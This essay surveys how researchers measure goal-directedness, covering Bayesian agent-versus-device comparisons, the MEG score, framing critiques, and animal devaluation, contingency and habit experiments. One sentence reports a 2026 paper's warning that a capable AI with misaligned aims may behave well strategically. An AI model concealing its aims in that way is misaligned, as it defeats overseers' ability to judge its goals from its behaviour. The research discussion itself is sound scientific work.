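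Two of these results are weaker than they look. On the random path, guessing among four moves for 100 steps would have scored 138.6, better than either mixture. The method still assigns a 92% probability to a device because it considers only devices and agents. For the triangle that turned at walls, the agent mixture predicted less well than the device mixture partly because every agent in it had a balloon as its goal. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that the triangle's goal could be described as avoiding walls, but the mixture did not include that goal. They find the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" simple enough to make the goal unnecessary.

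### Why the thermostat sits on the edge

Before presenting their experiments, Orseau and colleagues informally discuss three of Dennett's examples, including a falling stone and a thermostat. Newton's laws describe the stone better than a goal does, because "wanting" to reach the ground would not explain why it follows a parabola. The thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting".

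Under their formulas, the same behaviour can give very different probabilities of an agent, depending on which goals and situations the mixtures include. Suppose that someone watches a thermostat for 20 hours, 10 with the room too cold and 10 with it too warm, and that it always responds correctly. A device mixture with just these two situations gives the record a probability of 1/11 × 1/11, or 1/121. An agent mixture whose only goal is to keep the room near the setting gives it 1/21. The probability that the thermostat is an agent is then 0.85. If that goal is one of ten equally likely ones, and the other nine predict the record badly, the figure drops to about 0.37. If the devices instead respond to ten separate temperature readings, with two hours spent at each, the device mixture needs much more data to predict the thermostat well, and the probability of an agent rises above 0.99.

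The third example is a game-playing computer, for which Orseau and colleagues choose the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program. This network maps a board position directly to a move and plays well even without the full program's look-ahead search. A mechanical description would consist mostly of a huge list of numerical weights, while "it wants to win at go" takes one sentence. So it is very natural to take the intentional stance towards the network, although Orseau and colleagues call it entirely reactive.

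A system can be an agent in this sense without being a chooser, because a goal can be the shortest description of a system that never compares two moves. Training may have rewarded a game-playing network for moves that led to wins until it made good moves automatically. The network may also compare moves somewhere in its layers, but its record of games would look the same in either case.

Orseau and colleagues describe a version that replaces the hand-picked list of goals and rules with everything a computer can do. Each device is a program, and shorter programs get more weight. But a program can contain a planner and a goal, so every agent is also a device. Its description as a device is longer by at most the length of the planner, which puts a fixed limit on how much evidence for agency can accumulate. Penalising devices for computing time weakens this limit, but then everything may start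 to look like an agent, because agents' planning is not penalised. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest a handicap for agents, such as counting the length of each goal twice, but someone has to decide how large it should be.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that some such restriction is unavoidable. If an observer may attribute any goal to a system, together with any beliefs about its environment, then for every deterministic policy there is some combination of goal and beliefs that makes that policy the only optimal one. The proof uses an absurd but consistent attribution, in which the system believes that it must act exactly as it does or lose any chance of success forever. This attribution works even for the lectern, so optimal behaviour alone cannot distinguish agents from other systems. McGregor and colleagues call the result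 "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and present it as a challenge to methods like that of Orseau and colleagues.

The theorem does not refute the Bayesian comparison, which tests whether a goal from a limited or weighted list predicts behaviour better than rules do, not whether some goal fits. But the theorem does mean that the result depends heavily on which goals are listed and how they are weighted. McGregor and colleagues say that their framework cannot yet identify which attributions are better or more natural, and suspect that the answer has to do with limits on memory and computation.

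*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a test intended to avoid comparing predictions. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the situation. The observer assigns a belief to each internal state of a system, then checks that each new input moves the system to a state whose assigned belief is the previous one updated by Bayes' rule. The system's actions must also be optimal given those beliefs. This test is stricter than fitting a goal to behaviour because it constrains what happens inside the system, but the observer still chooses the problem that the system is supposed to be solving.

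### Goals against chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* uses maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better a goal predicts a system's decisions than a random guess does. It does not compare the goal's predictions with those made from rules.

This requires a prediction of how a system with a given goal would behave, and real systems pursue their goals with varying success. The paper therefore uses a whole family of predictions for each goal. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, the family contains the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in all other respects. This assumes nothing about the system except how well it does. The score uses whichever member of the family predicts the system best:

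MEG = the highest value, over all π′ in the family, of E[ln π′(*D* | what the system observes) − ln(1/*k*)]

*D* is the system's decision, *k* is the number of options, and E is the average over what the system actually does. If there are several decisions, the measure adds up their terms. For a single decision, each policy in the family picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility of that option). With β = 0 the policy picks at random, with a large positive β it nearly always picks the best option, and with a negative β it picks worse options more often.

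The paper's example is again a mouse, this time on solid ground. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, the mouse observes where it is, and it goes to the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, so the mouse's expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The best β makes the predicted probability of going to the cheese equal to 0.8:

*e*^β / (*e*^β + *e*^−β) = 0.8, so *e*^2β = 4 and β = ln 2

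The average log probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50 under this prediction and ln 0.5 = −0.69 under a coin flip. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A nat is a unit of information like the bit, but based on natural logarithms. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its average log probability is 0 and its score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, or one bit.

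The score measures the average evidence per trial. If the first mouse goes to the cheese in 16 of 20 trials, its record is about 47 times as likely under the cheese hypothesis as under coin-flipping. If it goes there in all 20, the factor is over a million.

MEG has several properties that a measure of this kind should have. It is never negative, and it is 0 for a system that acts completely at random and for any goal that the system cannot affect. Its maximum is the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of options, and a system reaches this if its policy is the only optimal one. The units of utility don't affect the score. If the cheese utilities are doubled to +2 and −2, the best β is half as large and the prediction stays the same. A method that fixed β at 1 would predict the perfect mouse better with the doubled utilities, and so would give it a higher score for goal-directedness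 even though its behaviour hadn't changed.

Another theorem is that if a decision affects next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its score for tomorrow is at least as high as its score for next week. A researcher can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the result. But a high score cannot show whether the system cares about tomorrow's state or next week's, because MEG has no counterpart to the cuts in the causal definition.

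If nobody knows a system's goal, a researcher can search a class of utility functions for the one that gives the highest score. The paper does this with a small neural network that assigns a utility to each position in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in one top corner and has to reach the other without falling off a cliff along the top row. Wind pushes it an extra square up with probability 0.3.

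An optimal agent with a single goal square scored 37.8 nats for the actual reward. The score fell to 16.8 with three goal squares and was 18.9 with four. The agent was still optimal, but more policies now did well, so its success was weaker evidence of a goal. The search over utility functions gave scores between 32 and 35 in every case. The agent always headed for the nearest goal square, so the search found a narrower goal that fitted its behaviour just as well.

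In another experiment, the agent made a varying share of its moves at random. When the share was 0.1, the score for the actual reward was only 2.4, far below that of an optimal agent. This is probably because MEG's predictions assume that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, while this agent was as likely to make a mistake next to the cliff as anywhere else. Orseau and colleagues' model, in which all wrong moves are equally likely, would fit this agent much better. A low score may therefore mean that a system does not have the goal being tested, or that its mistakes don't follow the pattern MEG assumes.

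### Full marks for the thermostat

Suppose the thermostat decides once whether to run the heater for the next hour. The dial is set to 20 degrees, and the room is equally likely to be at 17 or 23. Running the heater adds 3 degrees, and the weather takes away 1. Utility is higher the closer the room is to 20 degrees at the end of the hour.

| Room now | After an hour with the heater on | After an hour with it off | Better option |
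|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 19 | 16 | on |
| 23 | 25 | 22 | off |

The thermostat's rule picks the better option both times, and no other policy does as well. It therefore gets the maximum score for a choice between two options, 0.69 nats, the same as the perfect mouse. Over a day of 24 such decisions, it would score 16.6 nats.

The thermostat's rule makes the wrong choice at 19.8 degrees, so if the room is equally likely to be at 17, 19.8 or 23, the score falls to about 0.32. That is still well above the score of the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time.

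MEG alone does not exclude the thermostat, because it compares a goal's predictions only with chance. "It keeps the room near 20" predicts the heater's behaviour far better than a coin does, but so does the rule "it turns on below 20", which MEG leaves out. The comparison with devices includes that rule, which is why the thermostat is a borderline case under it.

If the heater is swapped for a cooler, the thermostat runs the cooler at 17 degrees and leaves it off at 23, which is the worst possible policy for keeping the room near 20. It still scores 0.69 nats because the family of predictions includes policies with negative β. A system that reliably defeats a goal therefore scores as high as one that reliably achieves it. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote and defends it on the ground that the score reflects how unlikely a performance is to be an accident, and failing every time is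 as unlikely by chance as succeeding every time. Readers who want to distinguish failure from success can multiply the score by −1 whenever the system does worse than chance.

With that change, the swap becomes informative. The thermostat's score goes from +0.69 to −0.69, while a person who understands what the switch now does would stay close to +0.69. A gadget that learns by trial and error would also recover its score, so a system could pass even the improved test without comparing outcomes. The paper leaves such tests under interventions to future work.

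A high score makes it unlikely that a system was choosing at random, but a system that always does the same thing can also score highly by luck. Imagine a wind-up toy that always rolls to the right. If the cheese is always on the right, the toy's policy is uniquely optimal, and it gets the maximum score for the goal of reaching the cheese. If the cheese is on each side half of the time, the toy's score drops to 0. Varying the situation can expose a lucky fit, provided that the researcher varies the right thing.

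### Whose frame?

So far, the verdict on the thermostat has changed with the list of goals, the description of its inputs, the model of its mistakes and the choice of competitor. Abel and colleagues would expect this, because they hold that agency cannot be measured without a frame. They argue that every system with outputs fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always heats the room to 20 degrees might have the goal of doing just that, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They also recall an old result about inferring rewards from behaviour, that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything a system does. Some further principle has to determine which goals are meaningful, and they regard the choice of that principle as arbitrary.

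Where the system ends also depends on the frame. Abel and colleagues cite the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on how the person is using it. In a learning program, the agent could be the whole neural network, or only its last few layers, with the rest counted as part of the environment. Such choices change basic quantities, including which policy is optimal, so they would also change a goal-directedness score.

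MEG gives the zero reward a score of 0. If every outcome is worth the same, the only policy in the family is the random one, so the goal doesn't help predict behaviour. The choice of variables remains a problem, as the paper acknowledges. With a flexible enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions. The broken thermostat, for example, gets the maximum score for the goal of keeping its heater on. Scoring a language model on the text it produces would be similarly uninformative. On the other hand, a system that strongly pursues something nobody thought to measure may get a misleadingly low score.

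Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more sceptical. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a system fits the model someone has used to describe it. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Random and optimal behaviour are the same in both cases, and Rajcic and Søgaard worry that the definition then makes any behaviour goal-directed.

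These two examples do little damage to MEG. When no action affects the utility, MEG is 0 for every policy. This score means that the cheese hypothesis predicts behaviour no better than chance, which seems right when there is no cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available in the grid without cheese, so all behaviours are equally directed at the cheese. That is true, but only in the sense that each is directed at it to degree zero.

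Their point about granularity is much harder to answer, because two goals that recommend the same actions in every situation tested get the same score. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or an end to its hunger. A researcher can offer olives to separate a desire for cheese from a desire for food, but will then have to separate a desire for olives from a desire for salty things, and there is no natural place to stop. In people and AI systems, the candidate goals may include ones that matter a great deal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a capable system with misaligned aims may behave well because doing so serves those aims, in which case good behaviour is weak evidence of what its aims are.

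Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid, each able to see the other's move and adapt to it. If one mouse turns away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. This creates a loop in the causal diagram, which MEG's kind of diagram does not allow. Methods from game theory can handle such loops, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This seriously limits the score's use for systems that deal with people or with each other, though, as Rajcic and Søgaard point out, there may still be something to measure.

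### What a relative score can still establish

A measure can be relative to a frame without being arbitrary. A car's speed is relative too, but speed limits can still be enforced because they refer to speed relative to the road. Once the observer has stated the variables, the candidate goals, the situations and the model of mistakes, anyone who repeats the calculation will get 0.19 nats for the mouse. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* claims no more than this, and describes MEG as measuring the evidence that a set of variables provides about a policy. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective. Even Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures as practical tools, if researchers state the assumptions prominently and use the measures only where they suit the case.

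Dennett had made a similar distinction long before. In *True Believers*, he says that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it works once adopted is "perfectly objective". He imagines Martians who can predict people entirely by physics. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they foresee every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. If that is all they see, they miss a pattern that exists whether or not anyone looks for it, which is that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

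This reply works better for some frames than for others. If a goal predicts behaviour under many descriptions of the inputs, several models of mistakes and a wide range of situations, the choice of frame hardly matters. It matters much more for the thermostat, whose probability of being an agent rose from 0.37 to above 0.99 when only the frame changed. If a researcher reports a single score without trying other reasonable frames, readers can't tell how much the score depends on the frame.

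Dennett also gives a reason to expect that prediction can reveal something about a system's insides, at least when the behaviour is rich enough. An ordinary thermostat has so few connections to the world that its control unit could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about its internal state is specifically about heat. Dennett imagines gradually adding to it an eye that can spot people shivering, enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to choose its own fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the same machinery could do fewer other jobs, and more of its internal states have to correspond to particular facts about the room. For Dennett, such a device eventually has beliefs about heat in the full sense. The scores in the grid worlds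 come from systems with four moves and a handful of balloons or squares, which are much closer to the ordinary thermostat.

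## Animal experiments that change what an action brings

A hungry rat that presses a lever to get food and a rat that presses out of habit whenever it sees a lever would both get a high score for the goal of getting food. To tell them apart, psychologists keep the lever the same and change the outcome of pressing it, or how much the rat wants that outcome.

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend two criteria they had proposed in 1990 for deciding when an animal's behaviour deserves an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires. The belief criterion is that the action depends on its effect, so the animal behaves differently once the action stops having that effect. The desire criterion is that the action depends on the animal's wanting the effect, so the animal performs the action less once it no longer wants the effect. Psychologists call an action that meets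 both criteria goal-directed. A habit, in contrast, is a learned response that a situation triggers regardless of what the outcome is currently worth.

Heyes and Dickinson think researchers need strict criteria because people readily see purposes, even in a sunflower that turns towards the light. They also expect to learn little from animals in their natural surroundings, because evolution has fitted most behaviour to those surroundings and a blind reaction looks as sensible there as a choice. The difference shows only when an experimenter gives an action a result it would not normally have.

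### Making the food disgusting

The standard test of desire, outcome devaluation, makes an action's outcome less wanted and checks whether the action declines before the animal can relearn the action. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type regardless of what they did.

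In the next stage, the experimenters taught the experimental group to dislike the food it had worked for and the control group to dislike the free food. As Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) explain in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, a rat eats the food and then gets an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After several such pairings, it eats much less of that food.

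Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but pressing produced nothing. The rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the rats that disliked the free food.

Like the experimental group, the control group had been ill and had come to dislike a food it knew from training, so neither illness nor a general loss of appetite can explain the difference between them. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days. In another they alternated within each session, which should have linked both foods equally with the place where the rats pressed, and the result was the same. Adams and Dickinson confirmed afterwards that the two aversions were about equally strong.

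The test must not include food. If each press delivered a pellet, a rat would taste something nasty and press less, but so would a learner that has no idea what pressing leads to and only does less of whatever came just before a bad taste. Without pellets, the rat never gets a nasty taste from pressing the lever. To press less, it has to combine two facts that it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now disgusting.

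Some made-up numbers show why the two kinds of learner come apart. Suppose one press in ten brings a pellet, and a pellet is worth 10 to a hungry rat. A trial-and-error learner stores only how well pressing has paid on average:

0.1 × 10 = 1

Illness then lowers the worth of a pellet to −5. The learner is not pressing at the time, so its stored figure stays at 1 and it goes on pressing. A rat that stores the two parts separately can work out a new figure:

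0.1 × (−5) = −0.5

Drescher's simulated agent is in this position once it has learned elsewhere that a fruit makes it ill. The test also excludes the trial-and-error gadgets that can adapt to a swapped heater.

Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting animals eat their fill of it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice had 45 minutes with a flavoured liquid food before a test without rewards. On one day they got the flavour they had earned by pressing a lever, and on another a flavour they had only been given elsewhere. After limited training, the mice pressed significantly less on the day they had filled up on the earned flavour. They drank about the same amount on both days, so the difference did not come from how full they were.

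### The rat has to taste it again

A rat can learn that pressing a lever brings sugar, fall ill after drinking the sugar, and still press as much as before. Balleine and Dickinson found this in the early 1990s with thirsty rats that pressed for a sugar solution in a single session and then got an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. When the rats could later press the lever but got no sugar, only those that had tasted the sugar again since their illness pressed less. Balleine and Dickinson concluded that a rat has to taste the sugar again to learn that it is now disgusting, a process they call incentive learning.

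Heyes and Dickinson use a similar problem with changes in hunger and thirst to show how easily a test can give a false negative. When a rat is thirsty instead of hungry, its pressing for a sugar solution changes only if it has already consumed the solution and the food pellets while thirsty, even though thirst would be expected to change how much it wants the solution. An experimenter who did not know this could wrongly conclude that wanting the sugar was never the reason the rat pressed.

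Incentive learning suggests that a rat looks up the value it stored the last time it had an outcome, rather than working out afresh how much it would enjoy that outcome. This is still compatible with choosing, because the rat uses the stored value to decide whether to take an action it hasn't tried since storing it. But it is a more limited process than imagining the meal and the nausea after it.

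Robert Rescorla got a different result in 1992 and 1994. His rats could press a lever or pull a chain, and one action earned pellets while the other earned a sugar solution. After a single pairing of one food with illness, the rats did less of the action that had earned that food, even though they had not tasted it again.

Balleine and colleagues suspected that the feeding equipment had affected the earlier results. In those experiments, a rat had to press the lever and then push a panel to reach the sugar, so the press was one step removed from the reward. Rescorla's rats had no panel to push. To test this, they trained 16 thirsty rats to do two actions in order, for example pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, first for water and then, in one session, for sugar. In the sugar session, the rats performed each action 5.5 to 6.9 times per minute on average. Eight rats received lithium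 chloride, which causes illness, immediately afterwards. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to link the illness with the sugar.

The next day, in a test without sugar, the rats that had the immediate injection did less of the second action than the others, but just as much of the first. In another experiment, every rat had the immediate injection, and half of them then tasted sugar again. The first action declined in the rats that tasted sugar again, but the second was unaffected.

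| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Illness straight after the sugar | no effect | declined |
| Tasting the sugar again after the illness | declined | no further effect |

According to Balleine and colleagues, the second action depends on a Pavlovian process, the kind that makes a dog salivate at a bell. Things the animal encounters just before the food take on some of the food's appeal, and lose it when the food loses its own. This process does not require the animal to know that its action causes anything, so an animal may pass a devaluation test without that knowledge if the action is too close to the reward. Experimenters who want evidence of choice should prefer an action further from the reward.

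The same experiment supports leaving the food out of the test. When the two actions earned sugar again, the rats with the immediate injection soon cut down on both, so testing only this way would have hidden the difference between the actions.

### Food that comes anyway

Contingency degradation tests the belief criterion. The experimenter delivers the outcome whether or not the animal performs the action, so the action no longer makes a difference. Balleine, in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, describes it in terms of two probabilities, that of the outcome given the action and that of the outcome without it. The action's effect is the difference between them:

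effect of the action = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Suppose a rat at first gets a pellet in 5% of the seconds in which it presses and in none of the others, a difference of 0.05. The experimenter then adds free pellets until one also arrives in 5% of the seconds without a press. The difference is now 0, and the rat would get just as much food by sitting still. If the free pellets come even more often, the rat gets less food by pressing than by sitting still. Balleine reports that people and rats both respond to such changes, and that people also change their judgement of how much effect their action has.

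The procedure resembles the second cut in Kenton and colleagues' definition of agents, in which the experimenter disconnects a choice from its effects. Pressing takes effort, so a rat has a reason to stop when pressing achieves nothing.

One objection is that free pellets may distract the rat, so that it presses less simply because it is busy at the tray. *Role of the Perigenual Anterior Cingulate and Orbitofrontal Cortex in Contingency Learning* (2016) explains that later experimenters dealt with this by training two actions with different outcomes and giving away only one of the outcomes. Distraction should reduce both actions, while knowledge of what causes what should reduce only the one that has become pointless. Marmosets with intact brains responded less in sessions where an action had become pointless. Marmosets with damage to either of two frontal areas kept up both actions, although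 they had learned to work for juice just as well as the intact animals.

A thermostat can seem to pass a careless version of this test. It switches its heater off when the room warms past 20 degrees, whether the heat comes from that heater or from the flat below. When the heat comes from the flat below, an observer might think the thermostat had realised its heater was no longer needed. Similarly, a rat full of free pellets may press less just because it is no longer hungry.

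A better test keeps the temperature the same whatever the thermostat does. Suppose a second heater adds 3 degrees in every hour that the thermostat's own heater is off. If the room is at 17 degrees and loses 1 degree an hour, it will reach 19 in an hour whether or not the thermostat runs its own heater. The thermostat still runs it, although this only wastes fuel.

Devaluation is harder to apply to a thermostat, because turning down its dial looks like devaluing warmth. If the owner turns the dial from 20 to 10 in a 17-degree room, the heater goes off at once, without any new experience of heating, so the thermostat appears to pass on this test alone. But the dial acts directly on the switch, and nothing in between represents what the switch does. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, turning the dial down to 10 would switch the cooler off, even though it needs to run to bring the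 room to 10 degrees. Hunger could act on a reflex in the same way. This is a good reason to require both criteria and, where possible, to vary what an action causes and what the animal wants in the same experiment.

The effects of brain damage suggest that the two tests don't measure exactly the same thing. Balleine describes rats with damage to any of three connected regions: the prelimbic cortex, the posterior dorsomedial striatum and the mediodorsal thalamus. These rats go on responding as if neither the contingency nor the value of the outcome had changed. Not all brain damage has this effect, so one test isn't enough.

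Rats with damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, another part of the striatum, fail one of the tests and pass the other. These rats learned to press one lever for pellets and another for a sugar solution. When healthy rats had eaten their fill of one food, they pressed less on the lever that earned it. The damaged rats pressed less on both levers, even though they could still tell the two foods apart. They also still responded to changes in which lever caused which food. A rat can therefore know what its actions cause but be unable to use the current value of each food to choose between the levers.

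### From action to habit

A rat that passes a devaluation test may fail it after more training. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) summarises the experiments. After moderate training, a rat presses a lever less for a food it no longer wants, but after extensive training it keeps pressing, because the press has become a habit that the lever and the chamber trigger by themselves.

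Overtraining does not remove a rat's ability to choose. Balleine reports that when experimenters inactivate the dorsolateral striatum, which habits depend on, an overtrained rat immediately becomes sensitive to the value of the food again. Inactivating the dorsomedial striatum instead makes a recently learned action habitual. He suggests that both processes run all the time and compete for control. An unpleasant surprise can also change which process is in control. Overtrained rats quickly stop pressing if the lever starts to deliver something noxious, and Balleine compares them to an inattentive motorway driver who becomes alert when a police car appears in the mirror.

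"Chooser" and "mechanism" therefore describe how an animal produces a particular action at a particular time. A rat can press the same lever as a chooser in its first week of training and as a mechanism in its fifth. A failed test shows only that this action, after this training, did not depend on its outcome. The animal may still be able to choose under other conditions.

Repetition itself may not create habits, either. In 1985, Dickinson argued that overtraining produces habits because the animal no longer experiences any link between how often it acts and how much reward it gets. If food becomes available about once every 30 seconds and the next press collects it, a rat that presses 20 times a minute gets hardly any more than one that presses 10 times, so it has little chance to notice that the food depends on pressing. Dickinson found that even brief training with such a weak link favours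 habits.

A conspicuous cue may also make animals less sensitive to what their actions bring. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017) tested rats for which the lever's appearance in the chamber was the signal to press. Neither contingency degradation nor devaluation changed how much they pressed. The devaluation had worked, because the rats ate much less of the food, even in the chamber where they had earned it.

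People have turned out to be much harder to train into habits in the laboratory. When de Wit and colleagues began their work, only one published experiment had shown that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. It compared 16 people who had trained for one day to earn snacks with 15 who had trained for three days. De Wit and colleagues failed to produce such an effect in five attempts between 2011 and 2016.

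In the first attempt, 74 students learned to avoid mild electric shocks. A white rectangle on the left of a screen warned of a shock to the left wrist, which the student could cancel by pressing a pedal with the left foot. The right side worked the same way, and a rectangle in the middle meant that no shock would come. One group had 6 training trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the student so, and ran nine more trials without any shocks. A student with a strong habit should have kept pressing the pedal for the disconnected wrist. The longer training did not make this more common.

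One of the other attempts replaced the shocks with loud noise, another used a task with rewards, and two repeated the snack experiment. Judging by the original result, 16 people in total would have been enough to detect the effect, and de Wit and colleagues planned for at least 24 in each group.

These results do not show that people have no habits. Ninety-nine trials provide far less practice than people get with everyday actions such as locking the front door, and announcing that an electrode is disconnected may make people think about what they are doing. De Wit and colleagues suggest that people with compulsive disorders, who often keep responding for devalued outcomes, may have weaker goal-directed control rather than the unusually strong habits that many researchers inferred. Their reason is that the tests seem insensitive to the amount of training, which is supposed to build habits.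 A failed devaluation test cannot by itself distinguish between these explanations.

*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) argues that poor devaluation procedures lead researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Someone who has eaten a bowl of crisps but would happily eat more still has a good reason to keep working for crisps. Weak devaluation would also make people with short and long training look more alike, which could hide a real effect of practice. Experimenters can guard against this by checking that the subject no longer wants the outcome, as they did in the lever-insertion experiment by offering rats the food.

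### Chicks on a moving runway

Reversing what an action does is a more drastic test of the belief criterion than making the action pointless. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, did this with 40 cockerel chicks that were four days old when training started and had hardly walked before. The chicks first learned to eat from a cup in a straight runway. Then photocells tracked each chick, and a motor moved the cup in the direction the chick walked. The cup moved half as far as the chick for 20 controls and twice as far for the other 20.

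If a chick starts at distance *d* from the cup and walks a distance *x* towards it, the gap becomes:

cup moves half as far: *d* + *x*/2 − *x* = *d* − *x*/2

cup moves twice as far: *d* + 2*x* − *x* = *d* + *x*

A control chick that starts 7.6 cm from the cup reaches it after walking 15.2 cm. An experimental chick that walks towards the cup drives it away. To eat, the chick has to retreat 7.6 cm, so that the cup catches up with it.

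Each chick had 100 trials over ten days and one minute to reach the cup in each. For half of the chicks in each condition only the cup moved, and for the rest everything they could see moved with it. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the chicks reached the food.

| | Moved half as far as the chick | Moved twice as far |
|---|---|---|
| Cup alone | 99% | 35% |
| Everything visible | 94% | 22% |

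With the motor off, all four groups reached the food in at least 96% of trials, so the experimental chicks were evidently hungry enough and could walk well enough to reach it. With the motor on, they mostly chased the cup away.

The chicks kept walking towards the cup even though this made it recede and walking away brought it closer. If chicks approached food because of what approaching does, they should have learned to stop, so their persistence counts against control by consequences. It seems more likely that the sight of the cup drew them forward whatever happened next. Nobody could tell these explanations apart in an ordinary farmyard, where walking towards food brings it closer.

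A thermostat connected to a cooler behaves just like these chicks. Hershberger designed the experiment to test the theory that animals are feedback systems of this kind. On his interpretation, a chick intends to see the food grow larger as it gets closer, and its legs move automatically to reduce the difference between what it sees and what it intends to see. The chick can select which object to approach, but not how its muscles move it there. So even if the experiment shows that walking is automatic, selecting a target might not be.

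Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks did reach the food in about 30% of trials, which might be enough for them to go on believing that approach brings food. Heyes and Dickinson replied in 1995 with the case of a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal came before food, and so pecked at the signal. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever it pecked. After a while without food, the pigeon stopped pecking, so food followed the signal again and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Food came only when the pigeon did not peck, so a belief that pecking brings food cannot explain why food made it start again.

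The argument works well for the pigeon, but the chicks varied more than a single success rate suggests. When everything moved, five of the ten experimental chicks never got beyond the nearest starting point and averaged about one success a day. Another chick succeeded in 54 of its last 60 trials. It faced the wall and stepped sideways until the shiny tape above the cup was directly in front of it, then lowered its head to eat. If it lowered its head too soon or too late, it chased the cup like the others.

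When only the cup moved, nine of the ten experimental chicks at some stage succeeded four times in a row from the farthest starting point. They first walked to a piece of tape that marked where they would meet the cup. As they improved, they began to turn towards the cup too early, which sent it away, and their success rate fell. Some chicks learned, at least for a time, to reach the food by walking away from it, but even with experience they could not keep suppressing their tendency to approach the visible cup.

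### How often does the wasp repeat itself?

The digger wasp *Sphex* has become the standard example of an animal whose behaviour looks clever but is not. She paralyses a cricket, drags it to the entrance of her burrow and goes inside, apparently to check that all is well, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In the popular story, one experimenter did this forty times, and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. Dennett used the story repeatedly over thirty years, and Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless routines.

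Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the wasp story to its source and followed the later experiments. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre published the original observation in 1879 and reported forty repetitions by one wasp. But he also described another colony of the same species, where the wasps pulled the cricket straight in after a few attempts, and he treated those wasps as exceptions. Later observers also got mixed results.

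| Observers | Wasps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, around 1900 | one American *Sphex*, tested on three days | pulled the prey straight in after 4, 4 and 7 repetitions |
| Gerard Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | up to 20 repetitions, then changed |
| Walter Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | 3 or 4 repetitions at most |
| Jane Brockmann, 1985 | 31 *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, 10 pulled the prey in sooner, 5 gave up looking for it, 4 did not finish for other reasons |

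Endless repetition was therefore not the standard result. Cognitive scientists got their version of the story from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge, who seems to have taken it from a popular science book. That book described the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph, but Wooldridge left it out. He also left out Fabre's name, which made the story harder to check.

Brockmann's twelve persistent wasps still need explaining, and nobody knows how long they would have gone on. But repetition can be useful. Brockmann thinks it is almost certainly an adaptation to prey that easily gets stuck when a wasp pulls it in backwards. Teschner pointed out that some wasps use the visit to turn round, because they have to come out head first to seize the prey. Parasites may also be a good reason to check the burrow again, so an observer who assumes the visit has no purpose may mistake caution for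 stupidity.

Even a truly rigid step is weak evidence about the rest of an animal's behaviour. Baerends studied the wasp species that repeated itself up to twenty times and found that a wasp looks after several nests at once. She inspects each nest, and how many caterpillars she brings later that day or even the next depends on what she found there. When he swapped the contents of artificial nests, she adjusted her deliveries, which an experiment that only moved her caterpillar would not have shown.

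The opposite mistake is to treat every change of behaviour as evidence of choice. A wasp that pulls her prey straight in after four repetitions may have worked out that the visit is useless, or her urge to go inside may have worn off. An ordinary thermostat would fail Fabre's test, because if someone opened a window every time the room reached 20 degrees, it would restart the heater every time the room cooled. Yet a simple counter could make it stop after the fourth time.

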